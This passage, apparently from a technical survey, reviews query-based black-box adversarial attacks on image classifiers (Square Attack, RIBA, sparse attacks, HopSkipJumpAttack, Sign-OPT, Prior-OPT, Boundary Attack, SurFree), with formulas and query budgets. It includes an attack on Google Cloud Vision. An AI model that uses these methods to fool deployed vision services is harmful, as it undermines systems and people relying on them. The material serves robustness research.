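| Scattered pixels | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One per channel | Independent random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
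| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The shape and signs of the changes account for most of the drop in the average number of queries. The striped start has its largest effect on the median, because it helps most with pictures that are easy to attack. On VGG-16 the median was 1 query, so the stripes alone caused an error on at least half of the successfully attacked pictures. Bandits had medians of 136 on ResNet-50 and 36 on VGG-16.

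While making this comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues found an error in the published evaluation code for Bandits, which selected test images without the preprocessing the networks require. After the correction, Bandits' $L_2$ failure rate on VGG-16 fell from 17.2% to 10.2%. They did not rerun NES, so the earlier finding that Bandits failed more often than NES on that network is no longer reliable.

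Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 allows visible changes. At a limit of 4/255 (about 0.016), the changes were imperceptible, but the median number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 11 to 213.

Square Attack is also useful against models whose gradients are misleading. One defence averages a network's predictions over random points around the image. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the defended network kept 76.1% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but only 0.4% under Square Attack.

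### RIBA: learning from every answer

Random search discards rejected changes without using the information they provide. Krone and colleagues designed their attack, RIBA, to use the model's answer to every query. It borrows from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method in which an "actor" proposes actions and a "critic" predicts how well they will do.

An action in RIBA is a complete perturbation $\delta$. The attack squeezes it into the size limit and adds it to the original picture:

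$$x'=\operatorname{clip}(x+\varepsilon\tanh\delta,\ 0,\ 1)$$

The reward $R$ is ZOO's log-probability gap at $x'$ with the sign reversed, so a positive reward means the model misclassifies $x'$.

The critic $Q$ is a network with one hidden layer of six units. It takes the 3,072 numbers of a 32 × 32 colour perturbation and predicts the reward. The actor isn't a network at all. It consists of a mean and a spread for each of the 3,072 numbers, and it samples $\delta=\mu+\sigma\xi$ with Gaussian noise $\xi$. After querying a few random perturbations to begin with, RIBA repeats this loop for the picture under attack:

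1. Sample a perturbation from the actor and query the model. Stop if the label is wrong.
2. Store the perturbation and its reward.
3. Update the critic 40 times on stored pairs, to reduce $(Q(\delta)-R)^2$.
4. Update the actor 120 times, to reduce $\alpha\log\pi(\delta)-Q(\delta)$, where $\pi(\delta)$ is the probability density with which the actor samples $\delta$.

The term $-Q(\delta)$ moves the actor towards perturbations for which the critic predicts a high reward. The other term keeps the actor's samples varied, and the attack adjusts that term's weight $\alpha$ automatically. Steps 3 and 4 use no queries.

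Little reinforcement learning remains in this loop, because an action never changes what the attacker faces next and so there is no sequence of decisions to plan. RIBA fits a small model, the critic, to the target's score and follows the critic's gradient. The fit must be rough, because the critic has about 18,400 weights and an attack often ends after fewer than 100 queries. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures, attacks averaged 107 queries with the logarithm in the reward and 579 without it.

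For ImageNet, Krone and colleagues still compute the perturbation at 32 × 32 and enlarge it. On a 224 × 224 picture, each number sets an area of about 7 × 7 pixels, and one model patch covers roughly five such areas. The edges of these areas line up with patch edges only every 112 pixels, so RIBA's search isn't organised by model patch. By the break-even rule for subspaces, the coarse grid helps if it contains more than 1/49 of the squared gradient. For the larger pictures that Inception-v3 takes, Krone and colleagues got better results by first repeating the small perturbation to fill 64 × 64.

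They attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures per model, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The averages and medians cover successful attacks only:

| Attack | ViT-B/16: success | Average | Median | Inception-v3: success | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
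| RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |

On the ViT, RIBA's median query count is 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, but its average is 52% higher because it needed many more queries on a minority of difficult pictures. The one extra picture on which RIBA succeeded can't explain the higher average, since it adds at most about 10 queries.

Krone and colleagues conclude that RIBA is better on difficult pictures, but their evidence comes from Inception-v3, where the hardest 5% took RIBA a median of 1,484 queries and Square Attack 2,442. On the ViT, RIBA was faster than Square Attack on the typical picture but slower on the difficult ones. Which attack is better on a ViT therefore depends on whether the evaluator cares about the typical picture or the total number of queries.

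RIBA can also send several perturbations at once, because its samples don't depend on one another. On CIFAR-10, batches of eight cut the number of rounds from 107 to 24. This saves time, but 24 rounds of eight are 192 queries, so it doesn't save money if the service charges per picture.

### Does the striped start suit CNNs better?

Krone and colleagues infer from these medians that Square Attack's start works badly on transformers. Square Attack's median was 3.3 times as high on the ViT as on Inception-v3, while RIBA's was only 1.2 times as high. They add that this start was designed for CNNs, before vision transformers appeared.

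This pattern is consistent with a poor start, which should mostly delay success on easy pictures and so raise the median. Square Attack's average was slightly lower on the ViT. In a ViT, all 14 patches in a column of the grid receive the same stripes, so their tokens shift by the same vector, apart from clipping. The start therefore produces only 14 different token changes across 196 patches. Nobody has shown whether this makes the start weaker.

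But the comparison involves only one CNN and one ViT, and CNNs differ greatly among themselves. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests, the median was 1 on VGG-16, 11 on ResNet-50 and 24 on Inception-v3. A factor of 3.3 is small compared with that spread. The two models also take images of different sizes, and RIBA enlarged its perturbations differently for each.

Krone and colleagues also did not vary the start while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. The squares, which also have a rationale based on filters, could be the cause instead. On ResNet-50, replacing the vertical stripes raised the median by a factor of at most 2.4. If the ViT lost a benefit of that size, that would explain only part of the gap. A direct test would count how many pictures each model misclassifies with the stripes alone and how many with independent random signs, which takes only two queries per picture.

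The results show that Square Attack's success on the ViT doesn't depend on finding individual weak patches. Krone and colleagues ran it with its suggested settings, and at least half of the successful attacks ended within 102 queries. Within the first 102 queries, every square was at least 25 pixels wide and touched four or more patches.

### Changing only a few pixels

Sparse attacks limit $L_0$, the number of altered pixels, but not how much each pixel changes. *Sparse-RS* (2020) applied random search to this problem. BruSLeAttack, by Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), adds a record of which pixels have mattered. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still treats it as the strongest score-based sparse attack.

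BruSLeAttack first draws a picture $x'$ of random colours, in which every colour value is 0 or 1. This leaves only the choice of which pixels to copy from it. A mask $u$ marks them with ones:

$$\tilde x = u\,x' + (1-u)\,x,\qquad \|u\|_0\le B$$

In each round the attack swaps some of the $B$ chosen pixels for others and keeps the new mask if the loss falls. If the loss rises after a pixel leaves the mask, the attack treats that pixel as influential and becomes more likely to retain it. It favours replacements where the random colour differs strongly from the original. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

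Vo and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ViT-B/16 and two versions of ResNet-50, limiting the number of changed pixels to about 200 or 500. The ViT was clearly harder to attack. Within 4,000 queries, the attack reduced both ResNets to the accuracy that the ViT still had after 10,000. In one example, changing the prediction from "minibus" to "warplane" took 80 pixels on the ResNets and 220 on the ViT. They suggest that a ViT depends less on a few pixels because it relates distant regions of the image even in its early layers. They did not test this explanation, and attention can also spread a local disturbance to every token.

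Attacks with thin coloured rectangles gave the opposite ranking. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) adds rectangles with random positions, angles and colours. For each addition, it tries 25 candidates and keeps the one that lowers the true class's probability most. Once the rectangles cover about 1% or 2% of the picture, the attack removes them one at a time and looks for better replacements. An untargeted attack with rectangles 24 pixels long reaches this coverage after about 21 additions, or 525 queries, if none overlap. A rectangle this long can't fit inside one 16-pixel patch, even diagonally.

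At the 1% setting, with up to 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks succeeded on 95.8% of pictures for ViT-B/16 and 92.8% for ResNet-50. They took an average of 1,106 queries on ViT-B/16 and 1,469 on ResNet-50, with each failure counted as 10,000. Targeted attacks, which used shorter rectangles, succeeded on 69.6% of pictures for ViT-B/16 and 31.8% for ResNet-50. Whether a ViT resists small visible changes better than a ResNet thus depends on the attack, and perhaps on the particular trained weights.

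A model's weights can affect the query count as much as its architecture. At the 2% setting, STROKE needed an average of 1,131 queries for ViT-B/16 but only 592 for DeiT-B, which has essentially the same design but was trained differently. Averages for the CNNs ranged from 176 to 796.

STROKE's lead over older attacks is less certain than its success rates suggest. The 1% is an average over the whole batch, including pictures on which the attack has already succeeded and stopped adding rectangles, while the rival attacks had fixed limits. If half the pictures stopped at 0.2%, the others could reach 1.8% before STROKE switched to replacements. Gupta and colleagues also copied most of the rivals' results from another paper. When they reran one of them, a single-patch version of Sparse-RS, on ViT-B/16 at 2%, it succeeded on 94.3% of pictures instead of the published 91.8%, but took 2,915 queries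 instead of 1,524. STROKE's 95.2% is barely higher than the rerun's success rate, though STROKE needed far fewer queries.

They also compared shapes of roughly equal area. On ViT-B/16, circles and ellipses took between 717 and 756 queries on average, against 1,067 for rectangles of 18 × 2 pixels, with similar success rates. Compact marks fall within fewer of a ViT's patches, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because squares of 6 × 6 pixels, which are as compact as the circles and have the same area, took 1,151. On ResNet-50, the squares took 1,485 queries and the circles 742. Such a large difference between a small square and a small circle suggests that something besides shape changed between the experiments.

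## Estimating a gradient from labels

A small change to the image usually leaves the label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels measures a slope of zero. The attacker can instead combine the labels from many queries into a number that varies smoothly, then estimate the gradient of that number.

### Top-k lists

A short list also makes targeted attacks harder. If the attacker wants a photo of skiers to be classified as "dog", that class is unlikely to be among the photo's top five, so the attacker can't see whether a change has made it more likely. Ilyas and colleagues instead start from a picture of a dog and make it more like the skiing photo while keeping "dog" in the list.

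When the list includes probabilities, their attack alternates between two moves. One brings the picture closer to the original $x$ by clipping every value to within a smaller limit:

$$\varepsilon_t=\min\{\varepsilon' : \operatorname{rank}(\operatorname{clip}(x_{t-1},\ x-\varepsilon',\ x+\varepsilon'))\le k\}$$

Here $\operatorname{rank}$ is the target class's place in the model's ordering. The other move uses NES to raise the target's probability, which allows the next reduction. If a step pushes the target off the list, the attack tries a shorter step. If that fails too, it relaxes the limit and tightens it more slowly.

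With $k=1$, the method succeeded on 93.6% of pictures. At the published settings, the perturbation limit starts at 0.5 and falls by at most 0.001 per round, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 450 rounds of 50 queries, or 22,500 queries. That is nearly half the median of 49,624 reported earlier. Ilyas and colleagues also used the method on Google Cloud Vision, whose scores were not probabilities. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1, they produced a picture that looked like the skiers but whose top label was "dog".

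When the list shows only the order of the classes, the attack needs a substitute for the probability. Ilyas and colleagues first turn the target's place into a score and then average it over small random changes $\eta$, whose entries are uniform between $-\mu$ and $\mu$:

$$R(x')=k-\operatorname{rank}(x'),\qquad \hat S(x')=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R(x'+\eta_i)$$

Suppose $k=5$ and the target is third on each of two pictures, so $R$ is 2 for both. Among ten noisy copies of the first picture, the target is second in three, third in six and fourth in one, so $R$ averages 2.2. Among ten noisy copies of the second, it is third in eight and fourth in two, so $R$ averages 1.8. The first picture is therefore better, although querying each picture once without noise gives the same $R$. In a blog post about the attack, Ilyas and colleagues call this average "noise robustness".

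Each average takes 50 queries, and NES needs 50 averages to estimate one gradient, so each step takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. The median attack with labels alone took 2.7 million queries, or about 1,080 steps, compared with about 990 steps when the top probability was visible. Almost all the extra queries therefore come from replacing the probability with an average. The label-only attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, but Ilyas and colleagues tested it only with $k=1$, so their results don't show how many queries a longer list would save.

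With $k=1$, the average depends only on the share of noisy copies that have the target label. At the published noise level of $\mu=0.001$, that share varies only when the image is within a few thousandths (in $L_2$) of the decision boundary, if the boundary is roughly flat there. Farther away, all the copies get the same label and the estimated gradient is zero.

### Bisection and HopSkipJumpAttack

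An attacker who has the original picture and any misclassified one can find a point on the boundary by bisection. The model labels the picture halfway between them. If the label is wrong, the halfway picture replaces the misclassified end, and otherwise it replaces the original end. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate a boundary crossing to within $1/2^{10}$ (about a thousandth) of the starting distance. If the line crosses the boundary several times, bisection may not find the crossing nearest to the original. If the classifier's answers are partly random, one noisy answer can also make the search discard the half that contains the crossing. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack described next to such classifiers.

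HopSkipJumpAttack repeats three steps:

1. Bisect between the current adversarial picture and the original to get a picture $x_t$ close to the boundary.
2. Estimate the boundary's normal at $x_t$, the direction perpendicular to it.
3. Move from $x_t$ along this estimate, into the region of wrong labels.

For the second step, the attack draws $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and queries $x_t+\delta u_b$ for each, where $\delta$ is a small distance. It sets $\phi_b=+1$ if the label is wrong and $\phi_b=-1$ if it is still the original one. The estimate is

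$$\hat n=\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\phi_b-\bar\phi)\,u_b$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $\phi_b$. Over a short distance the boundary is almost flat, so $\phi_b$ is the sign of $u_b$'s component along the normal. Multiplying by $\phi_b$ reverses every direction that led back to the original label. All the directions then point into the region of wrong labels, and their sum points roughly along the normal.

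Subtracting $\bar\phi$ corrects for bisection stopping slightly on the wrong-label side. If 70 of 100 answers are wrong labels, $\bar\phi$ is 0.4 and the weights become 0.6 and −1.4, so each rarer answer counts for more. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that this reduces the variance of the estimate when the answers are lopsided enough.

At the boundary, labels are almost as informative as scores. Each of $n$ random directions contributes about $0.8/\sqrt d$ along the normal, while the sum of all $n$ has a length of about $\sqrt n$. The cosine with the true normal is therefore about $0.8\sqrt{n/d}$, compared with $\sqrt{n/d}$ for exact slopes. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the exact mean square for $n$ perpendicular directions:

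$$\mathbb E[\cos^2]=\frac1d\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(n-1)+1\right)$$

For a standard ViT input, 200 label queries give a gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.029. The same number of score queries gives 0.026 with two-sided slopes and 0.036 with one-sided slopes.

This comparison leaves out the cost of reaching the boundary and assumes that the boundary is flat. If $S$ is the wrong class's lead over the original class, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $S$ changes, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright show that the average estimate satisfies

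$$\cos\ \ge\ 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|^2}$$

They therefore set $\delta$ to $1/d$ of the distance $D$ to the original. Moving that far in a random direction typically shifts the picture by only $\delta/\sqrt d$ along the normal, so bisection has to come within $D/d^{3/2}$ of the boundary. For a 224 × 224 colour picture this takes 26 halvings.

Steps this small work only if the model accepts pictures with very high precision. At a distance of 10, $\delta$ is about 0.00007, spread over 150,528 values. Values in ordinary 8-bit pictures are 1/255 apart, so rounding to them would erase nearly all of such a change. If a service accepts only 8-bit pictures, the attacker needs a much larger $\delta$, which causes more error from curvature.

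The third step shortens the distance whenever the line from the original meets the boundary at a slant, because the move along the normal shifts the line towards nearer boundary points on one side. In round $t$, the attack first tries a move of length $D/\sqrt t$, then halves it until the label is wrong. If the line already meets the boundary at a right angle, the attack has reached a stationary point, which may be only a local minimum. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove convergence to such a point for a two-class model when the attacker knows the exact gradient and uses steps of $D/t^q$ with $q$ strictly between 1/2 and 1, a range that excludes the $q=1/2$ used in practice.

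Round $t$ uses $100\sqrt t$ directions. Including the bisections, about 5 rounds fit in 1,000 queries, 16 in 5,000 and 42 in 20,000. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the median $L_2$ distance at these budgets was 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84. Targeted attacks, which started from an arbitrary picture of the target class, were still at a distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

### From pictures to directions: OPT

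Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, chose a different quantity to minimise. Instead of moving a picture along the boundary, their attack, OPT, searches for the direction $\theta$ in which the boundary is nearest. The boundary distance in that direction is

$$g(\theta)=\min\left\{\lambda>0:\ C\!\left(x+\lambda\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right)\ne y\right\}$$

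If the label first changes 12 units from the original in one direction and 9 units in another, the second direction is better. The label changes abruptly, but a slight turn of $\theta$ usually changes the distance $g$ only slightly. This holds even for some classifiers without gradients. Cheng, Le and colleagues used OPT on an ensemble of decision trees and found imperceptible adversarial changes within 30,000 queries.

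To measure $g$ for the first time, the attack walks outward in equal steps until the label changes, then bisects the last step. Later directions differ little from earlier ones, so it starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until it has the boundary between two points, and bisects there. The gradient estimate works as it does with scores:

$$\hat g=\frac{g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)}{\beta}\,u$$

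where $u$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is small. OPT averages this over 20 directions.

The difference in the numerator is much smaller than $g$ itself, so the attack has to measure both distances very precisely. Suppose $g$ is 10 and turning towards $u$ changes it by 0.001. An error of 0.0001 is then tolerable. Reaching that precision from a bracket 0.1 wide (1% of $g$) takes ten halvings, plus the queries that set up the bracket. On ResNet-50, OPT needed 71,100 queries to reach an average $L_2$ perturbation size of 6.98, and 237,342 to reach 3.11. An attack with full gradients reached 1.94.

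Cheng, Le and colleagues prove that OPT approaches a stationary point in a number of rounds proportional to $d$. The proof requires a smooth $g$ and sufficiently precise bisection.

### One query per direction: Sign-OPT

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, kept this formulation but removed most of the bisections. Once the attacker knows $g(\theta)$, a single query at that same distance in a new direction shows whether the new direction is better:

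$$\operatorname{sign}\big(g(\theta+\beta u)-g(\theta)\big)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } C\!\left(x+g(\theta)\dfrac{\theta+\beta u}{\|\theta+\beta u\|}\right)=y\\[2mm] -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the label there is still correct, the boundary is normally farther away in the new direction, so the attack should turn away from $u$. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer. Sign-OPT sums the signed directions, moves $\theta$ against the sum, and bisects again to find the new distance.

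Cheng, Singh and colleagues write that one evaluation of $g$ takes tens of queries. At 20 queries per evaluation, OPT needs about 4,000 queries to estimate the gradient from 200 directions, while Sign-OPT needs 200. Both also need one evaluation of $g(\theta)$. Using only the signs of the slopes discards their sizes, which reduces the squared cosine to $2/\pi$, or 64%, of its value with exact slopes. If progress is proportional to the squared cosine, Sign-OPT should still need about 20 × 0.64 ≈ 13 times fewer queries than OPT. Cheng, Singh and colleagues report 5 to 10 times fewer. Both attacks also search for a good step length, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

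| Average $L_2$ size on ResNet-50 | 4,000 queries | 30,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 83.85 | 16.77 | 4.27 |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 | 2.99 | 1.21 |

The full-gradient attack in this test averaged 1.51, so Sign-OPT eventually found smaller perturbations using only labels. These numbers can't be compared with those for HopSkipJumpAttack, because the two sets of experiments gave very different results for OPT. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright ran OPT on a ResNet-50 and got a median of 5.26 after 20,000 queries, less than a third of the average that Cheng, Singh and colleagues report after 30,000.

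Sign-OPT uses 200 directions per estimate. Fewer gave noisier steps, but the attack ended at about the same distance. Cheng, Singh and colleagues also tried to get more out of the signs by computing the shortest vector that agrees with all of them, and found that this version needed about as many queries. Their convergence result bounds the average size of the gradient after $T$ rounds with $Q$ directions each by

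$$O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt T}+\frac{d}{\sqrt Q}\right)$$

The second term doesn't shrink as the attack continues, so with $Q$ fixed at 200 the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack reaches a stationary point.

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack collect nearly the same information. Both query around a boundary point and add up signed random directions. Up to sign and length, the gradient of $g$ is the boundary's normal with the component along $\theta$ removed, because $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$. Cheng, Singh and colleagues found the two attacks comparable on small images, with HopSkipJumpAttack slightly ahead at first and Sign-OPT later. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern on a ViT, where HopSkipJumpAttack's average perturbation was smaller after 2,000 queries (19.4 against 25.3) but larger after 10,000 (5.6 against 4.6).

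### Adding gradients from substitute models

Cheng, Dong and colleagues added the gradient of a second model to a score-based attack. Ma and colleagues did the same for Sign-OPT, using one or more substitute models to guess the gradient.

The most useful guess would be the gradient of the substitute's own boundary distance. Bisection produces only a number, which the attacker can't differentiate directly. But the boundary is the place where the substitute's margin $h$, the true class's score minus that of its closest rival, reaches zero. If $\lambda_0$ is the substitute's boundary distance along $\theta_0$, the implicit function theorem gives

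$$\nabla \hat g(\theta_0)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta h(\theta_0,\lambda_0)}{\partial h/\partial\lambda\,(\theta_0,\lambda_0)}$$

so an ordinary gradient of the margin at that point has the right direction. The derivation assumes that the substitute classifies the original correctly and has smooth scores, that the line reaches its boundary, and that the margin is still changing along the line where it crosses. All of this happens on the substitute and uses no queries to the target.

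The attack makes the substitute gradients $p_1,\dots,p_s$ and the random directions perpendicular to one another. The simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, uses one query on each and weights them all equally, so an accurate substitute gradient counts no more than a random direction. If $p_1$ were exactly the true gradient, mixing it equally with 199 directions perpendicular to it would give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07.

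Prior-OPT therefore measures how much each guess is worth. It combines the random directions into one vector $v$ of length 1, using signs, and then bisects to find the slopes along $v$ and along every substitute gradient:

$$\hat g=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p_i)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p_i+\frac{g(\theta+\sigma v)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,v$$

where $\sigma$ is a small step. With 200 directions in all, one substitute and 20 queries per bisection, an estimate costs 199 + 2 × 20 = 239 queries. Suppose the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true one. By Ma and colleagues' formulas, the estimate then has a cosine of about 0.10 with Prior-OPT, 0.036 with Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.029 with Sign-OPT.

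For one substitute model and a 224 × 224 image, the paper's condition for Prior-OPT to beat Sign-OPT is a cosine above 0.002. This assumes that both methods use the same number of directions, which takes Prior-OPT 39 more queries. If Sign-OPT uses 39 more queries to try additional random directions, the threshold rises to about 0.013, which is still low.

Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures per model. Their substitutes for the ViT were ResNet-50 and ConViT, a vision transformer with a built-in leaning towards CNN-like processing. The table gives average $L_2$ sizes for untargeted attacks:

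| Attack on a ViT | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The CNN alone helped early on, but by 5,000 queries Prior-OPT had fallen slightly behind plain Sign-OPT. The cosine may have dropped below 0.013 late in the attack, or there may have been errors in the measured slopes or the step length.

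Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, state that substitute gradients become much less useful when one model is a CNN and the other a transformer. Some of the ViT results support this. When Prior-Sign-OPT used a single substitute, the average perturbation size after 10,000 queries was 4.3 with ConViT and 4.9 with ResNet-50. But a CNN substitute can still help. Ma and colleagues also attacked a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, that uses a large ViT with 14 × 14 patches. ResNet-50 alone reduced the average size after 10,000 queries from 35.7 to 18.2, ConViT alone reduced it to 14.4, and five substitutes together reduced it to 5.7. In this test they used only pictures that CLIP and all five substitutes classified correctly.

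Targeted attacks benefited less. On the ViT, Prior-OPT with both substitutes averaged 12.7 after 20,000 queries, worse than Sign-OPT's 8.3, while Prior-Sign-OPT reached 7.5. This is possibly because the line that leads to the target class in the ViT may not reach that class in the substitute. The attack then uses whichever other class it finds there, so the gradient may point towards that class instead of the target.

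The random directions remain necessary. Ma and colleagues ran targeted attacks on another transformer, GC ViT, with ResNet-50's gradient as the only direction. The average perturbation size was 53.7 after 1,000 queries and 53.4 after 5,000, and it was still 53.4 after 20,000. Sign-OPT, which uses only random directions, had reached 13.2 by 20,000 queries.

### Faster convergence with momentum

All these attacks change $\theta$ by plain gradient descent. In December 2025, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added a form of momentum. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector $m_t$ that accumulates past gradient estimates. It estimates the next gradient at a point between the two,

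$$\tilde\theta_t=(1-\alpha_t)\theta_t+\alpha_t m_t$$

with $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. There it combines random directions by their signs into a vector $v_t$ of length 1 and bisects to measure the slope along it. The slope times $v_t$ gives a cautious estimate $g_1$, which updates $\theta$. Because $v_t$ captures only a small part of the gradient, $g_1$ is far too short on average. The momentum update uses a rescaled version:

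$$g_2=\frac{d}{\frac2\pi(q-1)+1}\,g_1$$

With $q=200$ directions on a 224 × 224 picture, the factor is about 1,180. The average of $g_2$ over many draws equals the true gradient, as the convergence proof requires, but a single draw is extremely noisy. The PARS-OPT variant adds substitute gradients, as Prior-OPT does.

Xu and colleagues prove that the gap between the current boundary distance and the best possible one shrinks like $1/T^2$ over $T$ rounds, whereas their bound for Sign-OPT shrinks like $(\ln T)/T$. The proof covers an idealised algorithm that the practical one only approximates. It also assumes that the boundary distance $g$ is smooth and convex, although $g$ need not be convex.

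The faster rate also says little about attacks of realistic length. For ARS-OPT, the guaranteed progress depends on $T$ multiplied by the expected squared cosine, which is about 0.00085 for 200 random directions. A budget of 10,000 queries allows fewer than 50 rounds, so the product stays below 0.05 and the guaranteed improvement is negligible. The case for momentum therefore rests on the experiments. Xu and colleagues tested Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows, and a CNN, Inception-v4. The table gives average $L_2$ sizes after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones:

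| Attack | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 9.90 | 19.95 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 7.21 | 6.96 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller search space | 3.99 | 3.79 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| Prior-OPT, two substitutes | 4.90 | 18.33 | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 3.23 | 6.90 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

Momentum helped most in targeted attacks, where Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT improved only slowly on Swin. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lower risk of getting stuck in local minima. In untargeted attacks, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4, but on the CLIP model it reduced the average perturbation after 10,000 queries from 35.7 to 24.0.

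In the third row, the random directions come from a space of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions. For untargeted attacks, this reduced the perturbation by a factor of 1.8 on Swin and 2.4 on the CNN. Part of the CNN's larger gain may come from its larger input, which has 268,203 values compared with Swin's 150,528. Even so, the result does not suggest that searching a smaller space works better against transformers than against CNNs.

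## Searching for the smallest perturbation with labels only

HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT use most of their queries to measure the decision boundary, which doesn't itself improve the adversarial image. An attacker can instead start from an image that the model already misclassifies, test changes to it directly, and keep any change that brings it closer to the original image without restoring the original label.

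### Boundary Attack: a move sideways, then a move inwards

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such search to work on ImageNet. For an untargeted attack, it draws pictures of pure noise until the model gives one a different label from the original's. A targeted attack starts from any picture of the target class. Each step then has two parts:

1. Move the current picture sideways in a random direction, by a fraction $\delta$ of its distance from the original, keeping that distance the same. Query the model.
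2. If the label is still wrong, move the picture towards the original by a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distance and query again. Keep the new picture if its label is wrong too.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it goes. Over a short enough distance the boundary is almost flat, so about half of the sideways moves should leave the label wrong. If far fewer do, the attack reduces $\delta$. It also reduces $\epsilon$ when too many inward moves fail. The attack has converged when $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

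A flat boundary is enough to explain why progress slows. Let $D$ be the current distance, $D^*$ the distance to the nearest boundary point, and $\psi$ the angle between the boundary's normal and the line from the original to the current picture, so that $\cos\psi=D^*/D$. Suppose the sideways direction has a component $a$ along the normal. Moving sideways and then inwards as far as the boundary shortens the distance by a fraction of about

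$$\frac{\delta a}{\cos\psi}-\frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

The second term arises because the sideways move follows a sphere, which curves back towards the original's side of the boundary. The best choice is $\delta=a/\cos\psi$. In $d$ dimensions $a^2$ averages about $\sin^2\psi/d$, so the average reduction with ideal steps is

$$\frac{\tan^2\psi}{2d}=\frac{(D/D^*)^2-1}{2d}$$

For a 224 × 224 colour image, an ideal step shrinks the perturbation by one part in 3,000 when it is ten times the minimum size, one part in 100,000 at twice the minimum, and one part in 1.4 million at 1.1 times the minimum. Reaching twice the minimum from a distant start takes about 43,000 ideal steps, and going from there to 1.1 times the minimum takes another 220,000.

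The ideal step length is unknown in practice, and half of the attack's random directions point the wrong way. On ResNet-50, the attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per picture to converge. The median $L_2$ size of the perturbation was then about a third smaller than with Carlini and Wagner's attack and about 15% larger than with DeepFool, both of which use the full gradient. The perturbation became almost imperceptible after far fewer queries.

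### SurFree: choosing the move by geometry

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) also tries random directions, but it uses geometry to get the largest reduction in perturbation size from each one. It makes no queries to estimate normals to the decision boundary.

Let $u$ be the direction from the original $x$ to the current picture, and $v$ a random direction perpendicular to $u$. In the plane that contains both, the boundary is roughly a straight line through the current picture. The point on this line nearest to $x$ is the foot of the perpendicular from $x$. The attacker doesn't know how the line is tilted, but the foot always lies on the circle whose diameter joins $x$ to the current picture, because any angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. The points on this circle are

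$$z(\theta)=x+D\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v)$$

and each lies at a distance $D\cos\theta$ from the original. At $\theta=0$ the point is the current picture, and at 90° it is the original. Between the current picture and the foot, every point on the circle has a wrong label. Beyond the foot, every point has the original label. Bisection over $\theta$ therefore finds the foot. If $D$ is 10 and the foot lies at 30°, the new distance is 8.66.

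SurFree first finds which way the line tilts by testing angles of 30°, −30°, 20°, −20°, 10° and −10°, stopping at the first that produces a wrong label. It then refines the angle by bisection. If all six tests fail, it drops the direction and makes the test angles 2% smaller for the next direction.

Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with three attacks that estimate normals, all starting from the same misclassified pictures. GeoDA and QEBA do so in a space of low frequencies, while HopSkipJumpAttack searched the full pixel space. The table gives the share of 350 ImageNet pictures for which each attack reached an $L_2$ size of 10 or less on ResNet-18, a small CNN:

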